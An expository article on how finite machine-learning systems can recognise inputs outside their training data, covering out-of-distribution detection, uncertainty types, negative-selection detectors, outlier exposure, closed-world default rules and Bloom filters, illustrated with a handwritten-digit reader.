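# How a finite learning system can represent what it does not know

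## The problem: finite memory and inputs without limit

A machine-learning system is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It is a bounded system because it has a fixed amount of memory and has learned from a finite number of examples. Its input space, the set of all possible inputs, is usually far larger than the set of examples and often infinite. The examples give the system grounds for an answer only in one part of that space, the known region, but most systems produce answers outside it too. The builder's problem is to make the system detect when an input falls outside the known region, so that it answers "I don't know" or refers the input to a person instead of making a confident mistake.

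Several fields work on this problem under different names, including anomaly detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields share most of their ideas but developed them separately. Economists and logicians have a parallel literature on what they call unawareness.

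### A digit reader and its inputs

A program that reads handwritten digits might take in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible grey levels per pixel, and output one of the ten digits. MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, uses this format. Researchers assembled it in the early 1990s from the handwriting of American census workers and high-school students.

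An image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁶²⁷² possible images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. That number is finite, but no memory could hold even one bit for each image. Nearly all of them look like television static. The rest include every digit anyone could write, along with every letter, shoe and face shrunk to the same size. The digit reader accepts all of them because it checks only the size of the grid.

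Some input spaces are infinite. An alphabet of k characters gives kⁿ texts of length n, and infinitely many if texts can have any length. Salehi and colleagues define the input space as lists of d real numbers, which is a larger infinity because no infinite sequence can include them all. Computers round real numbers, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but 784 numbers at 32 bits each still give about 10⁷⁵⁵² of them. At these sizes, the distinction between finite and infinite hardly matters to someone building a system.

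### Confidence, scores and thresholds

The digit reader is a classifier: it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. If it is a neural network, its last layer computes ten numbers, the logits l₀ to l₉, and a function called softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of class c = e^(l_c) / (e^(l₀) + … + e^(l₉))

The class with the largest share is the answer, and its share is the confidence. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax by construction cannot return "none of the known classes". Softmax also exaggerates small leads. If one logit exceeds each of the other nine by 5, its share is about 94%, whether the logits are 5 and 0 or −20 and −25. Confidence therefore measures how far one digit is ahead of the others, not whether the image resembles any digit.

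Training fits the network to images from a training distribution. The distribution consists of the process that produced the images (who wrote, with what pen, how the scanner cropped the page) and how often that process yields each kind of image. An input from the same process is called in-distribution, and any other input is out-of-distribution, or OOD. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the usual premise that all inputs will be in-distribution the closed-world assumption, and say it is hard to maintain once a system is in use.

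To decide which inputs to refuse, the system computes a score for each one and compares it with a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more suspicious input, and the system treats any input that scores above the threshold as unknown. The simplest score is one minus the confidence. With this score and a threshold of 0.1, the digit reader answers only when its confidence is at least 90%. Declining to answer is called abstention, and the share of inputs that the system answers is its coverage.

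Researchers mostly judge a score by two measures. AUROC is the chance that a random unknown input gets a more suspicious score than a random known one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of real digits through. AUROC covers all thresholds, while FPR95 describes one that a builder might use.

Neither measure depends on how common unknown inputs are, so both can mislead. Suppose a digit reader with an FPR95 of 20% receives 9,900 images of digits and 100 of letters. It refuses 80 of the letters but also 495 of the digits, so about six in seven of its refusals are mistakes.

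Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tried the confidence score on a small digit network that misread 1.69% of its test digits. They then showed it images that were not digits at all:

| Images shown to the digit network | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 86% | 0.96 |
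| Printed letters (notMNIST) | 92% | 0.85 |
| Photographs in black and white | 87% | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |

The confidence is useless here as a probability of being right, since the network was on average 91% confident about the digit in pure noise. It works fairly well as a score, which only has to rank inputs, because real digits tended to get even higher confidence. These results are old and come from a small network, but the pattern has lasted. Yang and colleagues reran the same score on a different digit network and got an AUROC of 0.915 against letters and clothing, which have plain backgrounds like MNIST's, and 0.985 against textures, objects and scenes, which look nothing like MNIST.

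### Four kinds of ignorance

A single score lumps together conditions that call for different remedies.

One is ambiguity, as when a handwritten stroke could be a 1 or a 7. The network has seen thousands of both, but the image does not show which one the writer meant. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of such digits, Ambiguous-MNIST, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how they used a network that compresses images into short codes and expands the codes back into images. They picked a point between the codes of two digits and expanded it into a new image.

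Training data can also be thin. A 7 with a bar through its stem belongs to the task and has a right answer, but the training set may contain very few of them. This happened with the digits used to make MNIST. Students crossed their 7s far more often than census workers did, and programs trained on census workers' digits misread under 1% of census workers' digits but about 10% of students'. The two groups' digits differed in other ways too (the census digits were cleaner in general), but all the differences were within the task.

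A letter or a shoe is a problem for a digit network because it is a kind of input the network never saw in training. Dhamija and colleagues showed one such network characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and it gave most of them a high softmax score for some digit. A threshold strict enough to reject them would also have rejected most of the real digits. This result is much more discouraging than Hendrycks and Gimpel's, probably in part because the network reduced each image to two numbers so that the researchers could plot it, which left little room to separate digits from letters.

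Last, the system may have no concept for the right answer. Suppose the form starts to allow a dash for "no reply". None of the ten outputs means "no reply", so every output is wrong. The same problem can occur when the image looks familiar. A handwritten capital O can match a zero pixel for pixel, so once the form allows letters, the correct reading may be one that the digit reader cannot express, and no measure of how strange the image looks will detect this.

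Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give a similar example with a coin in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. One can estimate the coin's bias from repeated tosses, with a reliable margin of error. If a new rule then makes "invalid" a possible result, the earlier tosses can't be used to estimate how often it will occur. They note that in such conditions, assessing the uncertainty becomes as hard as making the prediction, and perhaps impossible.

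### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Two standard terms cover these four conditions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same sort does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give 50% to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

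Uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from ambiguous inputs and epistemic when it comes from too little data. To show the difference, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large portions of Dirty-MNIST, their mixture of clean and ambiguous digits. The spread of the softmax probabilities across classes, their measure of ambiguity, stayed about the same. Their measure of how densely training examples surrounded an input rose, as expected if more data reduces epistemic uncertainty.

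A common formula splits the total. Let H be entropy, which measures in bits how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and suppose several different networks all fit the training data. Then

H(average prediction) = disagreement between the networks + average H of each network's own prediction

with the disagreement standing for epistemic uncertainty and the last term for aleatoric. Say two networks look at the doubtful stroke. If both give 50% to 1 and 50% to 7, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one is certain of 1 and the other certain of 7, the average prediction is the same 50–50 and the total is still 1 bit, but now all of it is epistemic. Anyone who sees only the average cannot tell the two situations apart.

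Researchers define the concepts behind the formula in different ways. A position paper on language-model agents, *Position* (2025), considers this case of two models that completely disagree. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, it is at its maximum. If it means how many candidate models remain, it is close to zero, because only two are left. The paper also identifies a third definition, based on how well the training data support the prediction. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object that researchers use two words for several distinct quantities, and that the disagreement term is only an estimate, sometimes a very poor one, of how much uncertainty further data would remove.

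The third meaning is the useful one for the shoe. Most researchers classify uncertainty about unseen kinds of input as epistemic, since the training data offer no support there. But networks may not disagree about a shoe, and a single network's softmax shares don't reliably show that the input is unfamiliar either. Mukhoti and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same data could give the same out-of-distribution image very different predictions, one concentrated and the other spread out. They add that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for such an image. The probability of label y given image x is p(x, y)/p(x), which is zero divided by zero if the training process never produces shoes, so there is no correct value for the share of shoes that are 7s.

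The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra measurement can separate classes that used to overlap. If the form were a tablet that recorded the order and direction of pen strokes, many doubtful 1s and 7s would become readable, but the builder would need new examples to train the system to read them. The two labels make sense only once someone has fixed the inputs, the possible answers and the family of models.

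When a system lacks a concept, its set of possible answers is itself wrong. Egré and Bonnay (2012), in *Metacognitive perspectives on unawareness and uncertainty*, distinguish uncertainty about which answer is correct from unawareness of what the answer might be. Uncertainty depends on the strength of the evidence, while unawareness depends on whether one has the concepts to state the possibility. Ten probabilities that sum to 1 can express any degree of uncertainty among ten digits, but they cannot express an eleventh option. Economists found the same problem. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) recounts a 1998 result by Dekel and colleagues that the standard model of decision-making, which starts from a fixed set of possible states, cannot consistently include an agent's unawareness.

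Unawareness also contributes to overconfidence. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) gives the example of an investor who is too confident in a firm partly because he has never thought of a certain sophisticated type of fraud. Softmax does something similar when it divides all the probability among ten digits.

Unawareness can be partial, though. In *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Halpern and Rêgo construct a logic in which an agent can know that there are facts it is unaware of without being able to name any of them. Similarly, the digit reader could have an output that means "something else", which would not require a list of what else there might be.

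### When an opponent picks the input

AUROC and FPR95 measure performance on random draws from some collection of unknown images, but an attacker does not choose images at random. Suppose the digit reader processes cheques and lets through only one in a million of all possible images. About 10¹⁸⁸² images would still pass, and a forger needs only one. A forger who has a copy of the network, or who can submit images and see the results, can search for one by changing an image a little at a time and keeping the changes that raise the confidence.

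*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a threshold on softmax confidence helped somewhat in rejecting unknown objects but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which people construct to draw a confident answer. Attacks can also stay close to ordinary inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a text classifier correctly labelled negative, but labelled positive after someone changed one "this" to "that". Yang and colleagues list detecting attackers among the uses of OOD detectors. That seems fair if the attacker has not studied the detector, but a good average score is weak evidence of safety against one who has.

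A builder therefore has five decisions to make, in roughly this order. The first is what to keep from the training data, since memory cannot hold the whole input space. The second is how to turn an input into a score, and the third is where to set the threshold and what should happen beyond it. The fourth is what, if anything, to guarantee about inputs nobody has seen. The fifth is how to test the system on such inputs when any test set contains only inputs that somebody thought of.

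## Why unknown inputs cannot be listed, and what sampling them achieves

A digit reader can't recognise every unknown input by enumeration, which would mean storing images that are not digits and refusing any input that matches one closely enough. Memory is too small for an arbitrary set of unknown inputs, stored examples are too far apart to cover the inputs between them, and for some systems no procedure could produce the list at all. Builders can still use a sample of unknown inputs, and how well that works depends mostly on whether the sample resembles the unknown inputs that turn up later.

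### Counting

A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ sets of inputs. Suppose the digit reader took images of only 20 pixels, each black or white. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such images. A set of unknown images can include or leave out each one, which makes 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible sets, so storing an arbitrary set takes 1,048,576 bits, one per image. A clever encoding hardly helps, because there are so few shorter descriptions that fewer than one set in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The real digit reader has 2⁶²⁷² possible images, so storing an arbitrary set of them takes 2⁶²⁷² bits.

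If inputs can be texts of any length, no program can describe some sets of inputs, even with unlimited memory. Every program is a finite text, so we can number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number all texts the same way. One set contains text i exactly when program i does not accept it. This set differs from the set program 1 accepts in whether it contains text 1, from the set program 2 accepts in whether it contains text 2, and so on. No program accepts exactly this set, so there are more sets of texts than programs.

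The sets that matter in practice are not arbitrary, though. For example, the eight words "all images with more black pixels than white" describe 431,910 of the 20-pixel images. Putting "not" in front of a description of the known images gives a description of the unknown ones.

D'haeseleer (1996), in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, worked out how much memory a description of the unknown needs. Imagine a set of detectors, patterns that match unknown strings and never known ones. If they matched every unknown string, anyone could recover the known set by going through all possible strings and keeping those that no detector matched. Perfect detectors must therefore hold at least as much information as the known set. If the builder lets a fraction P of unknown strings slip through, and the N known strings are random, the minimum falls to about

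N × log₂(1/P) bits.

For a million bits of known data in 32-bit strings, that comes to 3,245 detectors of 32 bits each if 10% of unknown strings may pass, and 6,489 if only 1% may. The bound holds for any method that never rejects a known string, including neural networks. It grows with the number of known strings, not unknown ones, as long as the unknown strings far outnumber the known. So a system can describe the unknown strings in modest memory if it doesn't list them.

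### Covering

Even if each stored example could stand for every input near it, the number of examples needed would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and each example covers a cell with sides of length 0.1, covering the cube takes 10ᵈ cells: 100 in two dimensions, 10 billion in ten, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an image of 784 pixels. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert use the same arithmetic in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems* to explain the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase they trace to Bellman's work on optimising functions of a few dozen variables.

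Balls, a more natural shape for "everything within a certain distance", do even worse. The largest ball that fits inside the cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten dimensions, and less than one part in 10²¹ in 41 dimensions. Covering a 41-dimensional cube would take more than 10²¹ of these balls, although each is as wide as the cube.

No finite number of bounded cells can cover an unbounded space, because some large enough ball contains them all and everything outside it is uncovered. An unbounded cell, such as "every point more than ten units from the origin", avoids this problem by covering an infinite volume. But the builder has no examples from the places this rule describes, and so needs some other reason to believe it.

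### Deriving

Some systems store statements instead of images. Suppose a system has a finite list of axioms and knows whatever follows from them. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some", a program can list every consequence of the axioms by generating all possible proofs, shortest first, and printing what each one proves. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consequence has a proof, so each will eventually appear.

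No program can, in general, list the statements that do not follow. If one could, a user could run both programs until a given statement appeared on one of the lists, and so decide whether it follows. Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all of first-order logic. If the system has searched for an hour without finding a proof, the statement may not follow, or the proof may take longer to find.

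This argument applies more narrowly than the other two. Some restricted theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, have a decision procedure, so both lists exist for them. The argument also doesn't affect a digit reader, which always finishes its calculation in a fixed number of steps. It matters for systems that reason from a store of facts, where more memory and time would not remove the difficulty.

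### Random detectors and their holes

A builder who can't cover every unknown input might still cover most of them. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues tried this in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), using a method now known as negative selection. To detect changes to computer files, such as those a virus makes, they copied the way the body produces T cells, which are immune cells whose receptors have a large random element. The thymus destroys the cells that react to the body's own proteins, and the survivors can react to foreign ones.

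The program cuts a file into strings of equal length, which together make up "self". It generates random strings of that length and throws away any that match a self string, where two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. The rest become detectors. If a detector later matches a string in the file, the file has changed.

In one of their examples, self consists of 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2. The random string 1000 fails because it agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, and 1100 fails because it agrees with 0000 in the last two. The string 1101 does not agree with any self string in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector. If a virus changes 0000 to 0001, the detector matches the new string in the last two positions, which reveals the change.

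If the virus changes 0000 to 1000 instead, the change goes undetected, and adding more detectors would not help. Any detector for 1000 must start with 10 or have 00 in the middle or at the end. Those that start with 10 also match 1011, and the others also match 0000, so the program throws them all away. Of the sixteen four-bit strings, only 1101 is a valid detector. It catches eight of the twelve non-self strings and misses 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010. Researchers call such undetectable strings holes.

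Loose matching is what makes the method affordable. With 32-bit strings and r = 8, each detector matches about 5% of all possible strings, so 46 detectors should catch a random change about 91% of the time, however large the file is. Finding those 46 is the expensive part. Forrest and colleagues replaced one string in a random file with another random string, repeated this 1,000 times for each file size, and got these results:

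| Strings in the file | Random strings tried to get 46 detectors | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 8.5% |
| 32 | 240 | 9.9% |
| 64 | 1,253 | 12.4% |
| 96 | 6,618 | 13.0% |
| 128 | 34,915 | 15.7% |

The largest of these files is only 512 bytes. By the formula, a 4,000-byte file would need about 10²⁴ attempts under the same matching rule. A stricter rule reduces the number, and later algorithms construct detectors directly in time proportional to the size of the file. The rising share of missed changes is harder to fix. It is probably due at least partly to holes, which the formula leaves out.

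Real viruses were easier to catch than random changes. A virus called Timid added about 76 new strings to a small program, and ten detectors caught it in all 100 trials. When a single character was changed instead, 50 detectors caught the change 38% of the time, and 100 detectors caught it 76% of the time.

D'haeseleer proved that holes can arise under any practical matching rule in which every detector matches the same number of strings. For any chosen string, the known set could contain, for each detector that matches it, another string that the detector also matches. The program must then discard all of those detectors, which makes the chosen string a hole. The share of strings that are holes depends on the settings. For a random file of 500 16-bit strings with r = 9, 38% of all possible strings were holes. For 500 32-bit strings with r = 12, only about one in a million were, but each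 detector matched just 0.27% of strings, so covering the space would take at least 370 detectors even if none overlapped.

Holes tend to lie close to the known strings. D'haeseleer notes that this can be an advantage when small deviations are harmless. It would usually be a drawback for a digit reader, because letters that nearly look like digits are the inputs most likely to cause confident mistakes. One proposed remedy is to shuffle the positions in every string before matching, using a different order at each site so that the sites have different holes. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert tested this and found that the shuffles scattered strings that had belonged together and left holes in regions where no known strings should occur.

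Later versions used points instead of strings and balls as detectors, and so faced the covering problem. In an earlier comparison on data with 41 dimensions, this version of negative selection had detected only 1–2% of anomalies. Stibor and colleagues investigated why. The program stopped adding balls once it estimated that they covered 80% of the space, but it based the estimate on five random points, so at 90% confidence it could be off by about 65 percentage points. On average, the program stopped after 1.4 balls. A better estimate would have revealed the problem but not solved it, because the space outside the normal data grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They conclude that it makes more sense to model the available examples than the space around them, and say the method is far from able to handle problems such as handwritten digits, which have 256 dimensions in a common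 benchmark.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, found a severe scaling problem on real network traffic and suggested using the method only to filter out bad detectors that another process had generated. The review *Artificial Immune Systems* (2010) describes the method as suitable only for small problems where the definition of normal is compact and unlikely to change. Research continued despite these limits, and *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the last decade* (2021) cites uses ranging from detecting ransomware to detecting false financial statements.

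The method appealed mainly because it seemed to need no examples of the unknown. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the version with balls needed both normal and anomalous examples to classify accurately, while a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, needed only normal ones. If a builder has to collect unknown examples anyway, random points are a poor choice. Random detectors in a digit reader would mostly detect static, which makes up nearly all of its input space, while the unknown images people give it are letters, smudges and crossings-out.

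### An output for everything else

A builder with a collection of such images can add an eleventh output, "other", to the digit reader and train the reader to return it for those images. Softmax can then return "none of the ten digits". Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) say in *Learning and the Unknown* that background or "garbage" classes like this have a very long history in machine learning but are not enough to handle unknown inputs.

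A network learns only what it needs to separate the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with photographs of cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class, and then tested it on the remaining 96 classes. It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice. Training had required it to separate porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, but not from other small furry animals, and the boundary it learned happened to put hamsters on the porcupines' side.

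If the digit reader's "other" class contained only shoes and faces, the network could learn to reject anything without thin pen strokes. Letters have thin pen strokes, so it could still accept them as digits. A serious builder would include far more than two kinds of object, and the network would then catch more unknown inputs, but it could make the same mistake with whatever the sample left out.

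### Outlier exposure

Instead of adding an output, the builder can train the existing ten to show low confidence on the collected images. This is outlier exposure, which Li and colleagues trace to a 2018 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over digits + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here f(x) is the network's output on an image x, and y is the correct digit. The outliers x′ have no correct digit, so their target is u, which gives each of the ten digits a share of 10%. The number α sets how much the outliers count. The function ℓ is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network's shares move away from the target.

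For a real digit, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the share the network gives the correct answer, so it falls to zero as that share approaches 100%. For an outlier, it is the average of minus the logarithm of each of the ten shares. The penalty for a shoe is lowest, about 2.3, when the network gives every digit 10%. If the network gives one digit 99% and splits the rest evenly, the penalty is about 6.1. After enough training, the network has low confidence on the shoe, so an ordinary confidence threshold flags it.

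This only works cleanly if the outliers are outside the known region. Suppose the outliers include handwritten capital Os, some of them identical to zeros. The target share for "zero" is then 100% when such an image comes from the digits and 10% when it comes from the outliers. If the two terms give that image equal weight, their total is lowest at 55%, the average of the two targets. With a 90% confidence threshold, the digit reader would refuse every zero of that shape.

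Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They used an image collection called TIN-597 as the outliers, set α to 0.5, and ran each method three times. Outlier exposure improved detection on all six test collections of unknown images except MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Li and colleagues suggest that the photographs in the outlier collection were too different from the digits to help.

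They then tested the networks on images that belonged to the ten classes but looked different from the training photographs. Some came from other collections, and others were CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, frost and similar damage. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these shifted images by over 10%, and it also made the network worse on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They argue that the method trains the network to make uncertain predictions on a large and varied range of images, and that this uncertainty spreads to unusual examples of the ten classes.

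For a digit reader, those unusual examples might be crossed 7s or digits from a new scanner. The measured loss probably overstates how many wrong answers a system with a threshold would give, since some of the misread images would also have had low confidence and gone to a person. But refusing valid digits makes more work for people, and the builder should weigh that work against the mistakes that outlier exposure prevents. The experiment used one kind of network and one outlier collection, so the size of the loss may differ in other systems, although the reason for it seems general.

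### Synthetic outliers near the boundary

Most collected outliers are easy to tell from the known classes, and a network learns little from one that it already rejects. Hard cases near the edge of the known region would teach it more, but they are rare in ready-made collections. Several groups therefore generate them. (Others train on images of pure noise, mainly to lower the network's confidence far from its data.)

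*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SynOOD. It starts from a training photograph, say of a panda. A model that handles both images and text names the other things in the picture, such as bamboo, a tourist or a railing. An image generator then redraws the photograph with these words as its prompt. An ordinary image classifier computes how suspicious the new picture looks, and the program uses the result to adjust the generator's random starting noise. After three rounds, bamboo or a railing has replaced the panda, while the style and setting remain.

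The second stage uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The system compares each input with the names of the known classes and with a large set of "negative labels", words for things outside those classes. It then computes K/(K + N), where K is the total similarity to the class names and N is the total similarity to the negative labels, and treats the input as unknown if the result is low. The system uses the synthetic pictures to train a small extra layer on CLIP and to adjust some of the negative labels, so that a picture of bamboo in a panda's enclosure ends up closer to a negative label than to "panda".

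Li, Jiang and colleagues report that SynOOD raised AUROC by 2.80 percentage points over existing methods and cut FPR95 by 11.13 points on a standard test with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. SynOOD added less than 1% to the model's size.

Generating pictures is still a form of sampling. The pictures lie near an existing classifier's boundary and show things the image generator had already learned to draw. The negative labels are also a list of the unknown, but a list of words covers far more than a list of images, since the word "bamboo" covers every photograph of bamboo. A list of words can't include things that have no name yet, and it would be little use to a digit reader that receives smudges and scanner faults.

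### When a sample is enough

The best defence of these methods is that a builder rarely needs protection from every possible image. The digit reader will never see most of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images it could accept. If the unknown inputs it does see come from the same process as the collected sample, the network can learn "unknown" as one more class, just as it learned the digits. D'haeseleer similarly advised that people who know which changes to expect in their files should work out the failure rate for those changes rather than for random strings.

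Li, Lu and colleagues accept this defence if the examples in the "anything else" class have some structure in common and represent the unknown inputs that the system will meet. One of their own results supports the idea that exposure to the right unknowns helps. They compared 54 networks on ImageNet, using as the unknown images a set from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. Networks that had seen ImageNet-21K in an earlier stage of training were much better at detecting these images, with almost no change in their accuracy on the known classes. The result is also a reason to be careful with high detection scores for networks trained on huge collections, because the "unknown" test images may resemble something they have already seen.

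A builder can expect the conditions to hold when something outside the network limits what can arrive. For example, if a digit reader processes one box on one printed form from one scanner, its non-digit inputs will mostly be letters, dashes, smudges and empty boxes. The builder can save a few months of rejected and misread images, have people label them, and use them as the sample. If the last month of images contains no new kinds of input, the sample is probably adequate for the next month, unless somebody redesigns the form or replaces the scanner.

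The same digit reader in a public phone app has no such limits, since people can point a camera at anything. Li, Lu and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where unknown situations are certain to occur but differ each time. Outlier training is weakest against a forger, who can look for images unlike anything in the sample. It can still remove many common mistakes in these settings, but the system also needs a default rule that treats an input as unknown even if nobody has collected a similar example.

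## What a finite system can store instead

A short description can cover an infinite set. "Every text except these", followed by a list of fifty, describes infinitely many texts, so a finite system can cover all its unknown inputs with a default rule. It can also store a compressed list of what it knows, a record of particular gaps, and an estimate of how often something new will appear.

### The default rule

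Databases have relied on default rules for decades. Suppose a college has 1,000 students and 200 courses, and each student takes four courses. There are 200,000 possible student-course pairs, but only 4,000 enrolments. The college stores the 4,000 and nothing about the other 196,000. If there is no record of Ana taking chemistry, the staff conclude that she doesn't take it.

Raymond Reiter named this the closed-world assumption in 1978. (Researchers on OOD detection use the same name for the premise that all inputs will be in-distribution.) Under Reiter's assumption, a basic statement is false if it does not follow from the database. This is safe when the database contains only plain facts and rules of the form "if these things hold, so does that", but it can fail when the database contains alternatives. If a record shows that Ana takes chemistry or physics, but not which, then neither "Ana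 takes chemistry" nor "Ana takes physics" follows. Both are therefore false under the assumption, which contradicts the record.

Keith Clark's negation as failure, also from 1978, is a version a computer can carry out. A program tries every way of proving a statement, and if they all fail, it concludes that the statement is false. The programming language Prolog works this way. Clark showed that these conclusions are correct if the rules are complete, meaning that a statement is true only when a rule makes it true.

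The two methods give different results when the search never ends. Suppose a database's only rules about scholarships are that Ana has one if Ben does, and Ben has one if Ana does. Under Reiter's rule, neither has a scholarship, because nothing proves that either does. A simple Prolog program would never reach an answer, because it would keep going back and forth between Ana and Ben. Programmers can detect some loops like this, but no program can list everything that fails to follow from a rich enough set of axioms, so no program can apply Reiter's rule in every case.

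Conclusions from a default rule are provisional, unlike those in ordinary logic, where a new premise never removes a conclusion. If Ana signs up for chemistry tomorrow, the new record removes the conclusion that she doesn't take it.

### When a missing record means "false"

Reiter and Clark both treat a fact that is not stored as false, but often it should be treated as unknown. The college can conclude "false" because it has to record every enrolment. If a hospital file does not mention a penicillin allergy, the patient may have none, or perhaps nobody asked. A database can handle both cases by storing one extra bit for each kind of fact, to show whether the list of those facts is complete. A missing record then means "false" if the list is complete and "unknown" if it isn't.

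Many lists are nearly complete, and a record missing from one of them is fairly strong evidence that there was nothing to record. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an event happened to someone, and they would remember it 95% of the time if it had. If they don't remember it, the probability that it happened drops to about 5%. If they would remember it only 20% of the time, the probability drops only to about 44%.

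People seem to reason roughly this way. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, describe a man who was sure he had never shaken hands with Richard Nixon, because nobody would forget doing that. They asked 14 students to judge short scenarios on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one, a girl has seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely she was to have also seen a robin. In another version, she does not remember ever seeing a robin.

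For memorable things such as a robin, the average rating fell from 2.39 to −0.97 when the character did not remember them. For less memorable things such as a wren, it fell less, from 0.12 to −0.59. The average was also lower when the character who didn't remember was an expert on the subject (−1.46) than when the character was a novice (−0.10).

It is less clear how people judge whether their own memory is complete enough for a missing memory to count as evidence. One idea is that they notice how many similar things they can remember. Gentner and Collins tested this in a second experiment, with characters who remembered either two or five similar things. The idea predicts that students would treat the missing memory as stronger evidence when the character remembered five, but they treated it as weaker. Both experiments were small, and the students judged fictional people's memories rather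 than their own.

A system that reads handwritten digits has to use "unknown" as its default. Its training images are far from a complete list of the digits people write, so an image's absence from them is very weak evidence that it isn't a digit. Some language models seem to have learned a similar default, with internal "can't answer" features that stay active unless the model recognises what a question is about.

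Default rules can also use degrees. The Set Theoretic Learning Environment, a project self-published in 2026, gives each input a degree of being known and a degree of being unknown, which always add up to 1. The second number therefore adds no information. Refusing inputs that are more than 40% unknown is the same as refusing inputs that are less than 60% known, and both numbers give the same AUROC. This is a reasonable way to write down a default rule, but how well the rule works depends entirely on how the system computes the first number.

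Two numbers carry more information than one only if they can vary separately. For example, a system could store the evidence that an image is a digit and the evidence that it isn't. The numbers might be 0.5 and 0.5 when strong evidence conflicts, and 0.05 and 0.05 when there is hardly any evidence. If each pair had to add up to 1, both cases would become 0.5 and 0.5, and the system could no longer distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

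### Compressing the list of known items

A default rule needs a way to check whether an item is known. The list of known items can take up a lot of memory, but a system that tolerates a few mistakes doesn't have to store it in full. In 1970, Burton Bloom described a way to compress the list, now known as a Bloom filter.

The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0, together with several hash functions. Each hash function maps an item to a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for that item. To store an item, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check an item, it reads the bits at that item's positions. If any bit is 0, the item was never stored. If all are 1, the item was probably stored, although other items may have set those bits.

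For example, with three hash functions, "cat" might set bits 3, 7 and 12, and "dog" might set bits 1, 7 and 9. If "hen" maps to bits 2, 7 and 9, the filter rejects it because bit 2 is still 0. If "cow" maps to bits 1, 3 and 12, the filter wrongly accepts it, because "dog" set bit 1 and "cat" set bits 3 and 12.

With n items, m bits and k hash functions, the chance of accepting an unknown item is about

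p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With the best k, about half the bits are 1 and the filter needs 1.44 × log₂(1/p) bits per item. For p = 1%, it needs 9.6 bits per item and seven hash functions. A filter for a million items takes 9.6 million bits, or about 1.2 MB, while a million uncompressed images from the digit reader's scanner would take 784 MB.

| Unknown items accepted | Bits per item | Size for a million items | Minimum for any method |
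|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.60 MB | 0.42 MB |
| 1% | 9.6 | 1.20 MB | 0.83 MB |
| 0.1% | 14.4 | 1.80 MB | 1.25 MB |
| One in a million | 28.8 | 3.59 MB | 2.49 MB |

The last column uses the minimum that D'haeseleer worked out for detectors, log₂(1/p) bits per known item. A Bloom filter always needs about 44% more than this.

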